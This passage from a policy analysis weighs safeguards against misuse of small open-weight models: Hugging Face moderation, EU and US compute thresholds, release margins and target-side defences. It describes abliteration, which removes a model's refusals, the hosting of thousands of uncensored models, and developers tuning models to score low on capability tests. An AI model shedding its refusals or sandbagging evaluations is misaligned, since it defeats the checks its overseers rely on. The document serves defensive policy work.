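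Staged deployment is less relevant to small open-weight models. One proposal, keeping part of a model on the developer's servers early in its release, does nothing about models that are already public. Another is to release a model in encrypted form, but current tools handle only tens of millions of parameters, so even a 9-billion-parameter model is hundreds of times too large. Watermarks, hidden marks that help identify a model or its output, might help investigators trace a small model after misuse. However, common modifications to a model, including the compression that lets many people run it at home, can make current watermarks for identifying its text undetectable.

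## Safeguards outside the model: hosting platforms, law and defence

Someone who runs a 9-billion-parameter model at home can remove its refusals, so the remaining safeguards are those they don't control. Hosting platforms decide which models are easy to download, laws put duties on developers, and likely targets can make themselves harder to attack.

None of these safeguards works reliably alone. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes defence in depth, with layers in training, in deployment, in monitoring after release, and in society's ability to resist and recover from harm. To take an invented figure, if each layer independently stopped half of all misuse, about 6% would get through all four. A model run on a home machine lacks the developer's filters and monitoring, and if the user has also removed its refusals, only the last layer is left and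 half would get through. Defences at the target therefore matter more for small open models than for hosted ones.

### Hugging Face's policy and how it is enforced

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. This wording comes from ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, part of an independent archive of companies' terms. The platform can remove a model or suspend the uploader's account, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to minimise the risk of their content generating child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, but this requirement does not mention hacking or fraud.

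Users can report a model, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion, which may also advertise the model. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says a partner company automatically scans models for malicious code. The scan protects users from viruses hidden in the files they download, but it doesn't test what code the model will write.

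Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These tags mean that someone has removed the model's safety limits. Abliteration does this by altering the weights that make a model refuse. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

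Hugging Face's enforcement looks inconsistent. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November Stokel-Walker found other models on the site with similar advertising, and the company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one. Another altered version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, with users required to accept conditions before accessing it. Its creator says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

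The count of 6,500 is a poor measure of danger, because a tag describes changes to a model's refusals, not its skill. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. The case of the ransomware group The Gentlemen, which wanted a local model but lacked the skill to run one, supports Woodward on this point.

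The policy's weak point is the word "designed", which makes the rule depend on how a model is marketed. An uploader can get round it by choosing a blander name. Hugging Face could test models' abilities instead. At the rate Wei and colleagues paid for computing, eight hours on one data-centre chip for each of 6,500 models would cost less than $234,000, although the largest models need several chips. But the original models would probably score about the same on these tests, because removing refusals doesn't add skill. Hugging Face would then have to decide whether to take a model down only because it lacks refusals.

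Removing models from one platform can also move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders short notice, and users copied the collection before the removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the models on Hugging Face that July. For removal to work, a platform should remove models before announcing the ban, and other platforms need to do the same.

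### What a platform can do about a written method

Publishing the hypothetical group's selection rule would not break either site's policies. GitHub, where many researchers post code, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing technical harm, unless the material had a dual-use purpose before the abuse began. A rule for choosing among ten attempts plainly has such a purpose, and so does a scaffold for authorised security testing, even after criminals adopt it. GitHub's exception protects tools that defenders need, and it leaves the decision to publish almost entirely to authors.

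A platform's power depends on the form in which a method reaches people:

| Form | What a platform can do | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Delete its own copy | Anyone rebuilding the method from another copy, or from memory |
| General code | Remove it and suspend the uploader | A programmer or a coding model rewriting it |
| Package that installs the method with an altered model | Remove it, which takes away the easiest route for novices | Sharing of copies that people already have |
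| Method running on the platform's own servers | Refuse requests and close accounts | A move to a home machine |

Packages deserve most of a moderator's attention, whereas deleting a description inconveniences mainly honest readers.

### The EU's threshold for training compute

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models partly by the number of operations used to train them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two thresholds. Above 10^23 operations, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose, and its provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

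Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, an estimate that the Commission also uses. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the higher threshold, and would need about 185 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Even a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens stays below the threshold, at 6.5 × 10^24 operations. Developers of small models are therefore usually not subject to the duties that concern misuse. If they use a free and open-source licence, they are also exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities.

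The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A model that runs on a laptop and has become good enough to use for fraud would not qualify.

The law also covers people who alter someone else's model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat such a person as the provider of a new model if the alteration significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the alteration must use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 9-billion-parameter model above, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Commission expects that few alterations currently reach that level.

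An inference-time method almost certainly doesn't count. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Choosing among ten attempts updates no parameters, so the group's rule uses no training compute under this definition. Including run-time compute would hardly change the result. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so ten attempts of 2,000 tokens each use 3.6 × 10^14 operations, and a user would have to run the method on 1.8 billion tasks to reach the one-third mark.

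This conclusion follows from the definition and is not an official ruling. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A lawyer could argue that a method which greatly improves a model "significantly changes its capabilities", regardless of how much computing it used. However, the provider's duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market, and a group that publishes only a description of a method does not do that.

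The accounting treats the same activity differently depending on who does it. A developer who has a model write 100 answers and trains a systemic-risk model on the best ten must count the computing for all 100 if the answers are not public. When a user generates 100 answers at home and keeps the best, none of the computing counts. Developers may also leave out the computing used to train a separate reward model, so the flaw-finding verifier, the riskiest part of the group's work, would add nothing to the total for the model it assists.

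The Commission gained its full powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, latest update) to December 2027 and August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). These powers do not cover a person running a downloaded copy at home, who is subject only to the ordinary criminal law on fraud and hacking.

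### US rules and chip controls

American rules have used the same measure with a higher threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed that September, also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes computation the developer uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Training the 9-billion-parameter model took about one-fiftieth of the threshold amount, and a university group that publishes a selection rule trains no model.

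That describes the California law as signed. In December 2025 another executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the group should have its university's lawyers confirm which rules apply when it publishes.

Export controls on chips restrict who can buy powerful data-centre hardware. They do little to limit the use of small models, which run on ordinary computers. When Puri wrote, neither of the two chips in the RAND simulations was under US export control, and every MacBook chip in the study was freely available worldwide. Consumer chips also get faster each year, which makes the controls even less effective against small models.

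Governments could in principle lower the thresholds until they caught small-scale misuse. Puri tested this idea by measuring the computing used by five ordinary workloads: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls, training recommendation engines and detecting spam. Each needed more computing than any of the simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns. With the computing used for one biomedical experiment, a misuser could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. Even if each piece took ten attempts, the total would be tens of millions, hundreds of times more than in the largest simulated disinformation campaign. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop the experiment and restrict spam detection, which is itself a defence.

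Five workloads are a small sample, but the gap is so wide that choosing different ones would probably not change the conclusion. Limits on computing still help where harm grows with scale, and Puri gives drone swarms and mass surveillance as examples.

### Testing with a margin for later methods

One alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Puri suggests testing models for abilities such as deception and persuasion, then reviewing those that score high more closely or restricting access to them. Puri also notes that good tests take expertise, that they go out of date quickly, and that a dishonest developer can tune a model to score low on them. A regulator would need enough staff to keep rewriting the tests.

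Such tests also miss methods published after release. A developer can respond by testing with the strongest elicitation available and then leaving a margin:

release limit = danger limit ÷ expected growth from later methods

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it can complete 20% of a set of exploit-building tasks. The developer expects people to use the model for two years, and expects three new methods in that time to each multiply its success rate by 1.3. Together they would multiply it by about 2.2, so the developer lowers the release limit to 9.1%. A model that scores 12% today would pass a 20% limit, but later methods could raise its score to 26%.

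Measurement error can matter as much as the margin. A model that completes eight tasks in a set of 100 scores 8%, which is below the 9.1% limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%, and a true rate of 15% could grow to 33%. The whole interval is below the limit only if the model completes three tasks or fewer.

The numbers are invented, but a factor of 2.2 is plausible. In Suvarna and colleagues' tests, letting a stronger model choose among 32 attempts doubled Qwen3.5-9B's score on the harder command-line tasks. A developer who had already tested that method would need a smaller margin, because the margin only has to cover methods nobody has tried yet. The multiplier fails when the model scores zero, because the result is still zero even though a new scaffold might add an ability that the formula can't predict.

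Anthropic used a margin of this kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It set a sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) so that a model would not cross a danger threshold between two rounds of tests. The policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, covered models that the company hosts and can test again. Developers of open-weight models need a margin more, because they can't recall a release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with retraining and several inference-time methods, but there is little sign that any open-weight developer now sets a numerical margin for methods that come later. Competition discourages such margins, because if one developer holds back a model at 12%, a rival may still release one at 15%.

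### Making ten attempts less useful

Likely targets can defend themselves without knowing which model an attacker uses. Repeated sampling helps an attacker most when they can retry and can tell which attempts succeeded, and a target can often interfere with both.

Limits on failed attempts are the simplest example. In the earlier case, ten attempts raised the chance of success from 2% to 18%. A system that locks the attacker out after three would hold it to 6%. A limit works equally well against methods nobody has published yet. It doesn't help when the attacker can copy the software and practise privately, or can move on to thousands of identical targets.

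Defenders need to find and repair software flaws before attackers find them. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is the best evidence that early access produces fixes. Nobody knows how many attacks those fixes prevented. They also came from a leading model, so they are weak evidence of what defenders could achieve with a few weeks' notice of a selection rule.

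Fraud is harder to detect from its content. A telephone scam script can sound much like honest telemarketing, Puri notes, so a filter for harmful text may miss it. People also struggle to spot fakes. In experiments that Puri cites, participants recognised fake faces and fake voices about 60% of the time, when guessing would give roughly 50%. Watermarks can help, but Bengio and colleagues note that fairly simple processing can remove or forge them, and someone running a model at home has no reason to add any.

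Companies can avoid relying on staff to spot fake emails by having them confirm every change of bank details with a call to a number already on file. The quality of the email then hardly matters, even if it was chosen from ten drafts. The losses justify the inconvenience, since fraudulent business emails cost $2.9 billion in 2023, according to FBI figures cited by Puri. That total covers every kind of email fraud, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed, and Puri doesn't measure how much such precautions save.

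Someone who misuses a model to plan a biological attack still needs materials and a laboratory. Puri proposes that officials identify and guard the raw materials and datasets that AI-assisted attacks would require. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check the customer and the sequence. These controls apply whether the design came from a small model, a large one or a textbook. Their effect is hard to measure because it is rarely clear what a refused customer intended. They matter more in biology than elsewhere because biological defence is so slow. Puri observes that it may be much easier to design and release a pathogen with AI than to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population.

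### Learning from incidents

Incident reports could show whether published methods contribute to real harm, but current reporting duties don't cover most of the relevant cases. The EU requires reports from providers of systemic-risk models, which excludes nearly all small ones. Providers also can't report what happens on a private machine, so the information has to come from victims, police and security companies. Puri notes that accounts of attacks rarely name the model.

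A useful incident report would record the model, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the evidence for each. The evidence matters because entries in incident databases can be overstated, as the OECD's entry on HexStrike AI was. Investigators who recover an attacker's machine could often find these details in its logs. If several reports named a research group's selection rule, the group would have a reason to withhold its next verifier, based on better evidence than any benchmark can give.

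Writing down expectations before an incident also helps, because people then can't fit their explanation to the event. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might occur and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute.

### Defenders' lack of money and staff

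The main objection to relying on these defences is that they all require somebody to do the work. Puri cites surveys in which organisations struggled with AI threats, often because they lacked money, expertise or any requirement to act. Regulation could specify which protections they need, but it would also add costs. Cairn's users broke in mostly through weaknesses their victims had left unfixed. A better tool for finding flaws would not have helped organisations that hadn't fixed the ones they knew about.

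The objection is strongest against defences that every organisation has to run for itself. A browser maker can fix a flaw once and protect users who never heard of it, and an email provider or bank can add a check for all its customers. Even a school with no security staff benefits from both. Funders who want to offset the risk of a published method would therefore get more for their money by paying maintainers of widely used software to write and distribute patches than by giving small organisations another scanner to run.
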